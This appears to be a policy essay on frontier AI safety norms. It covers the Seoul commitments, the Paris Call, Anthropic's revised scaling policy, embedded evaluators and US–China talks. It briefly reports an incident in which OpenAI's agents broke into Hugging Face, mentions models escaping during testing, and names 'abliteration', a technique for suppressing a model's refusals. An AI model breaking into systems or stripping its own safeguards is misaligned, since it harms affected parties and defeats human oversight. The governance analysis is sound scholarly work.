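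Liability puts pressure even on a company that doesn't care what people think of it, but it works poorly for the worst harms. A developer worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for only about a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. Insurers could help by charging careful developers less, but they have little reason to check how well a company manages a risk they don't cover. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

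The threat of losing market access has changed a developer's conduct much faster. Within about two weeks of the American restrictions of June 2026, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, improved its monitoring and agreed to work more closely with American authorities, according to Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns*.

That was a government order rather than a norm, and its motive is open to doubt. The July column in Business Standard suggests that the administration may have been pressuring Anthropic because the company had tried to set ethical limits on the Pentagon's use of its technology. If so, Anthropic lost access to customers partly because it followed a norm of its own.

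Among companies, conformity means trying not to look less responsible than one's rivals, which is hard to separate from fear of the law. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Google later did not join the Paris Call, which is not backed by law.

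Investors also compare a company with its rivals, but usually on growth. Governments can be investors too. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the Canadian government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer, shortly before Canada signed the Paris Call, which Cohere also signed. Canada now has a financial interest in a company whose safety it may have to regulate.

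A developer probably cares most about the esteem of its own staff and the researchers it wants to hire. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, but it removed that restriction in February 2025. Staff pressure can also work against oversight. When OpenAI's board, whose job was to oversee the chief executive, dismissed Sam Altman from that post in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days.

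Chinese developers have less to gain from the approval of Western customers or researchers and more reason to fear their own government. According to Business Standard, Beijing ordered Moonshot AI to get approval before taking foreign venture capital. The commerce ministry also discussed with technology companies whether to restrict exports of their best models.

### An earlier norm for companies: selling baby milk

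Kathryn Sikkink studied a norm aimed at companies, the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes, twelve years before she and Finnemore published their theory of the norm life cycle. In the 1970s campaigners accused formula companies of persuading mothers in poor countries to stop breastfeeding. Many of these mothers had no clean water to mix with the powder and could not afford enough of it.

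The campaigners used different tactics on different companies. An American order of nuns, the Sisters of the Precious Blood, owned shares in Bristol-Myers and sued it in 1976 over what it had told shareholders about its marketing. American shareholders had less influence over Nestlé, a Swiss company and the largest seller, so in 1977 campaigners started a boycott of its products.

In May 1981 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the code by 118 votes to one, with the United States voting against. The code rules out advertising formula to the public, giving free samples to mothers and offering health workers gifts to promote products. It also asks manufacturers to monitor their own marketing, whether or not their governments have passed a law.

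About three-quarters of WHO's members had voted for the code, far more than the third that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, but the companies changed much more slowly. Nestlé agreed to follow the code in 1984, after nearly seven years of boycott. By then it was also paying for a commission under Edmund Muskie, a former American senator, to investigate complaints about its marketing. Campaigners suspended the boycott but resumed it in 1988, saying Nestlé was still giving hospitals free formula.

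After forty years of support from governments, the norm had still not become routine for the companies. By 2024, 146 of WHO's 194 members had put at least part of the code into law, but WHO and its partners judged that only 33 had laws substantially in line with it. For a 2022 study, WHO and UNICEF surveyed 8,500 parents and pregnant women in eight countries. About half had encountered formula marketing, including 97% of those in urban China.

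The boycott put pressure on Nestlé through people who had never bought baby milk, because the company also sold coffee and chocolate. The same tactic might work on Google, which has many other products, but less well on Anthropic, which sells little besides AI. The code also had an advantage that a norm on frontier models lacks, because a government can protect its own children by banning formula advertising on its own territory, as India largely did in 1992, whatever other countries do. Regulating local sales of AI would not protect a country's hospitals from a cyberattack by a foreign AI agent.

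### What companies promised in Seoul, and what they did

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four more, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, joined later.

The companies were to publish frontier safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. The frameworks would set out their risk thresholds and explain how they assessed severe risks and kept models below the thresholds. Companies could leave out details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They promised not to develop or release a model that stayed above its threshold.

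METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in March 2025. The twelve included all five leading American developers, but not IBM, Mistral, Samsung or Zhipu. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February, which suggests the deadline mattered. The second *International AI Safety Report*, of February 2026, also found that twelve companies had published or updated frameworks during 2025, so the practice seems to have stopped spreading.

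In late 2025 Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, found the frameworks themselves weak. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Most companies had not said in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or what capability would make them pause development. The criteria were demanding for such a young industry, but such thresholds were central to what the companies had promised in Seoul.

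The evidence on the companies' conduct is mixed. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, while the company maintained that it was honouring them. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and released Grok 4 in July before publishing the final version in August.

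In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave its highest overall safety grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute campaigns for tighter controls, so it is not a neutral judge. Developers do sometimes show restraint. Business Standard reports that in April 2026 Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations and only for defensive cybersecurity. We can't tell whether Anthropic would have done so without its Seoul promise.

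Companies were most likely to keep their promise to publish a document, which was the easiest promise for outsiders to check. Outsiders find it much harder to tell whether a company measured a risk honestly or would abandon a profitable model.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

Official lists of who signed the Paris Call differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups, among them SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's organization LawZero. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The Dutch government says all nine governments signed on 9 November. Canada noted that its list was still being updated, so the three extra governments probably joined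 within hours.

Counting companies can mislead as much as counting states. Of the ten companies on the Canadian list, only Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly frontier developers. Microsoft and Mistral are debatable cases. Synthesia makes video avatars and Black Forest Labs makes image generators, so a rule for the most capable general-purpose models may never apply to them. Stanciuc notes that Google and Meta did not sign, and xAI is on neither list.

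The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the agreement as a framework built on earlier work, including the Seoul commitments. The two texts set different expectations for companies.

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Companies consider it "as appropriate" | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
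| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | None |
| Holding back a model | Yes, if its risks stay above the threshold | No such promise |
| Shutdown | No separate promise | Developers can stop models, including in training and internal use |
| Serious incidents | Companies work towards sharing information | All signatories share warnings and explore a new mechanism |
| Deadline | February 2025 | None |

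The signatories promised a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a public repository. This could be useful because companies now describe their tests in ways that are hard to compare.

The Paris Call is less consistent on who does the testing. One passage commits all signatories to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" under the oversight of national authorities. The passage on developers requires companies to support independent evaluation only where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing arrangements. A developer that already chooses its own testers could reasonably claim to comply. Neither passage requires testing before release.

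The promise on incidents is also cautious. Signatories want to classify incidents the same way and share timely information about serious cyberattacks and failures of control. But they only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text sets no deadline for companies to report anything.

The shutdown promise goes further because it also covers training and internal use. This improves on rules that apply only once a company sells a product, because a model can escape during testing, before it is sold. An outside engineer could test the shutdown mechanism in a staged exercise, but the signatories did not promise to allow one.

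Critics have concentrated on enforcement. Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the declaration, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the declaration can be without the United States and China.

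The signatories did promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize. That could become a strong commitment if governments wrote strict standards, but it requires nothing of companies where no standard exists. The standards may also differ from country to country. Libnanews reports that after the meeting Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

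### Do small numbers help?

A few companies should find it easier to agree than 193 states. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups find it easier to provide shared benefits, because each member receives a noticeable share and the others can see who contributes nothing. Five companies form only ten pairs, compared with 18,528 for 193 states. In the ozone talks, one dominant producer's support made a common rule much easier to reach. With so few companies involved, outsiders also know which ones to watch.

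But a small group can still fail if cheating pays well enough. Suppose that each developer earns 10 units of profit a year while all of them follow a rule. One that secretly skips the tests earns 25 in the first year, after which the others abandon the rule and everyone earns 5. Let d be the value today of one unit of profit next year. Following the rule is worth at least as much as cheating if

10 / (1 − d) ≥ 25 + 5d / (1 − d),

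which simplifies to d ≥ 0.75. A company that expects to compete for decades would normally meet this condition. A company that thinks the next model will decide the market cares much less about later profits, so it may cheat even though it loses in the long run.

The calculation also assumes that the other companies find out when one breaks a promise. They would quickly notice if a rival published no framework, but a rival could hide a weak test for years. Having few companies therefore helps more with promises to disclose something than with promises to hold back a model.

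Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay their products may be breaking it. Their legal risk would be lower if a government required the delay. Government involvement would also reduce the danger that the leading companies write rules mainly to keep newcomers out.

### Why one defector can undo the norm

Some norms become more effective with each additional participant, whereas others depend heavily on the least careful one. Suppose that an untested developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and that testing reduces the chance to 0.2%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of five developers causes a catastrophe is

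- 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, if none of them tests
- 1 − 0.998⁴ × 0.98, or about 2.8%, if four test and one does not
- 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1.0%, if all five test.

In this example, four careful companies remove most of the danger, so a partial norm is well worth having. But the one defector accounts for about 70% of the risk that remains.

The defector may do more damage than this, because the risks aren't independent. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try all five models and use the one with the weakest safeguards. The other companies may also lower their standards to keep up. In April 2025 OpenAI said in its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.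 Such a policy is understandable for a company that fears losing customers to a less careful one, but if several developers adopt it, one defection could set off others, as in Granovetter's reverse bandwagon.

### What open-weight models do to the count

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Before the release, a testing norm has one target, the developer. Afterwards, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run or change the model, and nobody knows how many people that includes. The developer cannot recall the copies, so testing before release matters more than it does for a model that stays on the company's own computers.

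Several promises in the Paris Call are hard to apply to these models. Developers can shut down only operations "within their control", which excludes copies others have downloaded. Signatories also acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique that finds and suppresses the internal signals associated with a model's refusals, so that it answers requests it would otherwise reject. They did not say what they would do about this risk, and they also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research and safety.

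Those benefits matter most to countries without a frontier developer. In its second brief, published on 22 November 2026, the UN scientific panel said that countries could adapt open-weight models to their own languages and needs at modest cost, and that this would let them avoid many AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Adapting these models could make countries less dependent on a few foreign suppliers, but it would not protect them from attacks by people who use someone else's model.

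Open models usually trail the best closed ones by some months. If the leading companies all agreed to keep a dangerous capability behind strict safeguards, the agreement might work only until a downloadable open model had the same capability. The Chinese government could lengthen that period by restricting exports of the strongest Chinese models, many of which are now open, but countries that rely on them would lose a cheap alternative to American products. A government or company that adapts an open model also has a reason to test it again before using it, because even harmless-looking changes can weaken the safeguards the original developer tested.

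## Do frontier companies follow these norms or write them?

Frontier companies both write these norms and follow them. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in 2023, and governments then asked its rivals for similar documents. California and the European Union have since given such documents legal weight. But the companies still decide most of what their frameworks contain, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the most demanding promise in its own.

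### Companies as norm entrepreneurs

Flohr, Rieth, Schwindenhammer and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Business in Global Governance*, argue that companies sometimes help create norms as well as follow them. Hurel and Lobato (2018), in *Unpacking Cyber Norms*, apply this idea to Microsoft, which in 2017 proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from cyberattacks by governments. The norm life cycle fits this case fairly well because Microsoft wanted to restrain governments rather than itself.

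The theory is harder to apply to a company that writes a norm for its own conduct. We normally detect persuasion by a change in the target's position, but a company that writes a rule already agrees with it. Compliance is also less informative, because a developer that promises to stop at a certain level of danger can raise that level shortly before reaching it and never break its promise. We therefore have to compare its conduct with earlier versions of its policy as well as the current one.

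Some evidence also suggests that norms of this kind work badly without penalties. The American chemical industry adopted a code called Responsible Care after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The code carried no penalties, so a firm could benefit from its reputation without following it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical firms.

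Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is more optimistic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition then pushes others to copy it. Amodei asks recruits who say they chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

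This is close to a norm cascade driven by esteem, but the main evidence for it is Amodei's own account. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care. The practice could still spread because of that overestimate, but its spread would then be weak evidence of what recruits believe.

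### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, where it also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea, so even this norm did not come from industry alone.

Before the Bletchley summit that November, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. It also issued a list of nine good practices. The first, "responsible capability scaling", was a general version of Anthropic's approach, so a government now expected Anthropic's competitors to have a similar policy. OpenAI published a framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. At that summit, sixteen companies promised frameworks with thresholds.

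The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models gave a regulator a role. Companies that sign the safety chapter must define levels of risk, decide before release whether a model's risks are acceptable, and send their framework and a report on each model to the EU AI Office. They must also report serious incidents by set deadlines. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties apply even to companies that don't sign.

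California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made the frameworks compulsory for developers that exceed the state's computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents, as Business Standard notes.

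| Document | What survived | What changed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | (starting point) | (starting point) | No |
| British request, October 2023 | Precautions that rise with capability | More companies, but a list of practices to consider | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds and a promise to hold models back | Each company sets its own thresholds | No |
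| EU code, July 2025 | Risk levels and a decision before release | A regulator sees the documents; outside evaluation has exceptions | Indirectly, through the AI Act |
| SB 53, September 2025 | A published framework | The company must follow it, but no minimum threshold and no duty to pause | Yes |

SB 53 holds a company to whatever it has written, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. Having two documents is defensible, since a company can set ambitious goals in one without risking a fine for missing them. But the ambitious document then probably remains a voluntary commitment, which the company can change more freely.

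The companies also influenced how strict the law became. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 a year later.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause ended

Anthropic had loosened its policy before 2026. In the 2023 version, it promised to define AI Safety Level 4 and early-warning tests for it before training a Level 3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections without publishing those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for Level 4, though not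 the warning tests.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a larger change. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate and said it would consider delaying development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

The company mainly argued that if one developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its place in safety research. It also argued that the science of testing could not yet produce the clear results that the 2023 policy relied on. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

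Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company is tempted to carry on. They said Anthropic had kept the promise only for cases where pausing would do little to hurt its competitive position. Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change showed methods of assessing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

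Both sides have a point. Suppose each of five developers will slow down only if the other four do. It is then stable for all five to slow down, and also for none to. If none has, good intentions alone will not get all five to slow down. In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic had raised its threshold. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, describes a further pledge in June 2026 to slow down if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

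The new risk reports did give outsiders something to dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and thought the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had been reached. Anthropic wrote the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it, but outsiders now have informed opinions on the question too.

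### Did the pledges of autumn 2026 spread?

Employees took the first collective step in July 2026, when 1,134 staff of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a joint letter. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists the letter among the calls that OpenAI's later proposal built on. Chief executives may have been following their staff, which would be good evidence of persuasion from below, or they may have been reacting to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that same month.

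In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its successors as reasons for slowing down. He proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step and asked governments to require its rivals to do the same. The second step would need legal support, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he suggested limited exemptions from competition law.

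Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. A company had proposed this norm, which is stricter than the pre-release testing governments had discussed or anything a summit had proposed for external testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest because it hopes to do this work itself, but the argument is sound.

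OpenAI soon made the same pledge. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company as supporters of the call to slow down, and Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as opponents.

On 29 September Huang's company nevertheless signed the White House Accord, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories of this voluntary agreement promised four layers of control:

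- technical monitoring of models during training and use
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, and will develop standards among themselves.

Support for outside evaluation had grown from one company to six in 17 days, which looks like a cascade. But the commitment had weakened, since a company could satisfy the Accord by inviting an auditor once a year. Governments had similarly accepted weaker terms to gain more signatories when they widened the summit declarations. Meta had refused to sign the EU code and would later stay out of the Paris Call, so it probably signed in Washington more because of the president's invitation than because of Anthropic's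 example.

On 30 November the two leading companies each proposed a limit on AI development. Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

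OpenAI suggested perplexity as part of the measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word, or piece of a word, the probability pᵢ at each of N places in the text, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2, which is a better score. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it depends on the text chosen and on how each model divides words, and a model that has already seen the text will do unfairly well. It also does not show what an agent will do with a password. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations and base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor a model's behaviour. Constantin notes that the company did not say where that threshold should be, who would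 check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

A small cascade therefore formed in favour of a weak form of outside evaluation, but none formed in favour of slowing down. Even the small cascade is uncertain evidence for the life-cycle theory. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists hacking incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between July and September, so these companies may have been responding to the incidents rather than to one another.

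### What outsiders could confirm

| Announcement | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR and Anthropic both describe working together; six METR staff have access |
| Outside auditors under the Accord | Not due until the end of the year |
| OpenAI's pause in September | OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Its essay and an earlier statement to investors |
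| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Its essay only |

The embedded evaluators are the best-documented change. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six evaluators have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove certain material, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. If METR thinks the cuts are excessive, it can say so publicly, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

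Amodei compares METR's work inside Anthropic to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside a large bank. But those officials have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. thezvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

An earlier project shows how much those secrets can matter. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also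 said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it does not show how well that newer arrangement will work.

The findings METR could publish were still awkward for Anthropic. The company's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. Even if the six-week delay stopped all progress, the average pace over a year would be 1.9 × 46/52, or about 1.7 times the old rate. The delay probably slowed progress less than that, because Anthropic kept improving and releasing other models.

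Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's reply that a six-week delay is substantial when only a few months separate the leading American companies. Amodei is right that the delay sets Anthropic back, but it may do little to reduce the danger.

Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, so outsiders cannot confirm the delay. The newsletter does find one reason to believe it, which is that Anthropic also reported the delay to investors, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares, the company said it had delayed a new model by more than a month. The filing also weakens the impression that the delay was a new concession in November.

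The 14-day wait is harder to check, because Anthropic allows safety and security research during it and decides for itself what counts. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the wait far too short. He supposes that AI systems able to build their own successors might need six more generations to become vastly more capable, in which case the waits would add only 84 days in total. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

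### Persuasion, avoidance or binding rivals?

If the companies are sincerely trying to persuade others, they should sometimes make sacrifices before anyone else does. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur, and let METR publish an unflattering result two weeks before its shares began trading. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pause in September had, in the company's words, a "real competitive cost". These are real signs of conviction, though the evidence of how much the companies gave up comes mostly from the companies themselves. The February reversal is evidence against their sincerity, because Anthropic dropped a promise that required sacrifice when its rivals failed to follow, but it doesn't rule sincerity out, since a sincere company could conclude that stopping alone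 would achieve nothing.

Another reason for a company to volunteer is to avoid regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, show that an industry can do just enough to make campaigning for a law not worthwhile. Suppose a strict law would be worth 30 units to the public and a campaign for it would cost 10, for a net gain of 20. If companies volunteer measures worth 21, the law would add only 9, which is less than the cost of the campaign.

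The Accord fits this pattern well. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), leaves open whether "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Brockman, who signed OpenAI's November essay, has also funded Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against a patchwork of state AI laws.

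Avoidance explains Amodei's public position less well, because he has asked for more law over time. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him in January as saying that transparency rules were the right place to start. By June he wanted mandatory testing, and by November he wanted regulators to be able to block training as well as releases. He also wrote that obeying such a law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

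But by October his company, Anthropic, had promoted a draft bill in Congress, according to Tech Trenches, which drew on a Politico report. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including parts of SB 53. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. After the draft leaked, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the language on state laws, and in November Amodei argued that federal law should mainly be a floor. The public essay is much stricter than the private draft, which is a good reason to judge the company by the bills it supports.

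The third possibility is that the companies want rules in order to bind their competitors, and they say so fairly openly. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards let progress continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". Anthropic will accept an initial wait of 14 days on its own, but Amodei wants the law to impose one of 60 to 90 days, which would also bind its rivals.

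Critics suspect a more self-interested motive, because a company can profit from an expensive rule that costs its rivals even more. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed in November, could easily afford testing, evaluators and a long wait, while a challenger would face the same costs with far less money. Amodei would exempt companies behind the frontier, which protects small firms but not one about to catch up.

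The reading that Anthropic wants to bind its rivals explains more of the record than the other two. It accounts for the company's weaker promise in February, its conditional pledge in June and its stricter demands for everyone in November. Anthropic could still be sincere under this reading, because a company that fears an accident has good reason to worry about other developers' models. Its response to a bill with the 60-to-90-day wait and no override of state law would help show whether it acts from conviction or for commercial advantage, especially if the bill also gave regulators power over models that Anthropic had already finished and wanted to sell.

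## Do state power, commercial interest and accidents explain the record better?

AI companies that ask for rules may mainly want to bind their rivals, and governments that campaign for AI safety may have other aims too. Three rival accounts explain the diplomacy of 2023 to 2026 with little reference to norms, pointing instead to the power of the United States and China, the economic interests of other countries, and the accidents of 2026. Great-power politics best explains why some texts are vague. National interest explains much about who signs, and accidents help explain why safety returned to the agenda when it did.

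### Washington and Beijing

On the great-power account, an AI forum lasts only while the United States and China find it useful. Chatham House argues in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that cooperation on AI is nearly impossible at present. It argues that the United States has no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights and training methods. A middle power cannot change either position by drafting a better declaration.

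The best evidence for this account is the AI dialogue between the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to reopen official talks on AI safety, which had been on hold since 2024, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the first session took place in September as part of the trade negotiations led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

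On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical, but only the American one refers to "super intelligence". Trump said Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

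Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that ten days later, after the leaders had met in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. It reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control.

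The dialogue could matter more than any middle-power text because these two governments have authority over nearly every company that trains a frontier model. If they agreed on a testing rule, they could order the companies to follow it, whereas the 20 countries behind the September Call for Control could at most keep untested models out of their own markets.

But the dialogue has not yet set a public rule for any developer. It is also fragile, because it is part of the trade negotiations and a trade dispute could end it. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the American government restricted remote access to advanced chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought such curbs would test the improvement in relations.

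Great-power rivalry can also explain who gets to use the best models. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a government expecting AI to decide wars would guard its models closely, even from third countries. The White House's request that developers withhold models from British testers fits this prediction, although its stated reason was the security of American systems.

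Defenders of the norm theories can reply that great powers still justify themselves in terms set by others, which they would not need to do if norms counted for nothing. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, defended the dialogue as a path to "global AI for good and for all" and said the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent's remark about testing before release also resembles what campaigners asked for in 2023.

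The reply is only partly convincing. China's own governance initiative of October 2023 had already called for AI to remain under human control, so Xi did not borrow the idea from Finland and Norway. Bessent spoke of exchanging methods rather than requiring tests. Trump offered no such justification before the September summit. He wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

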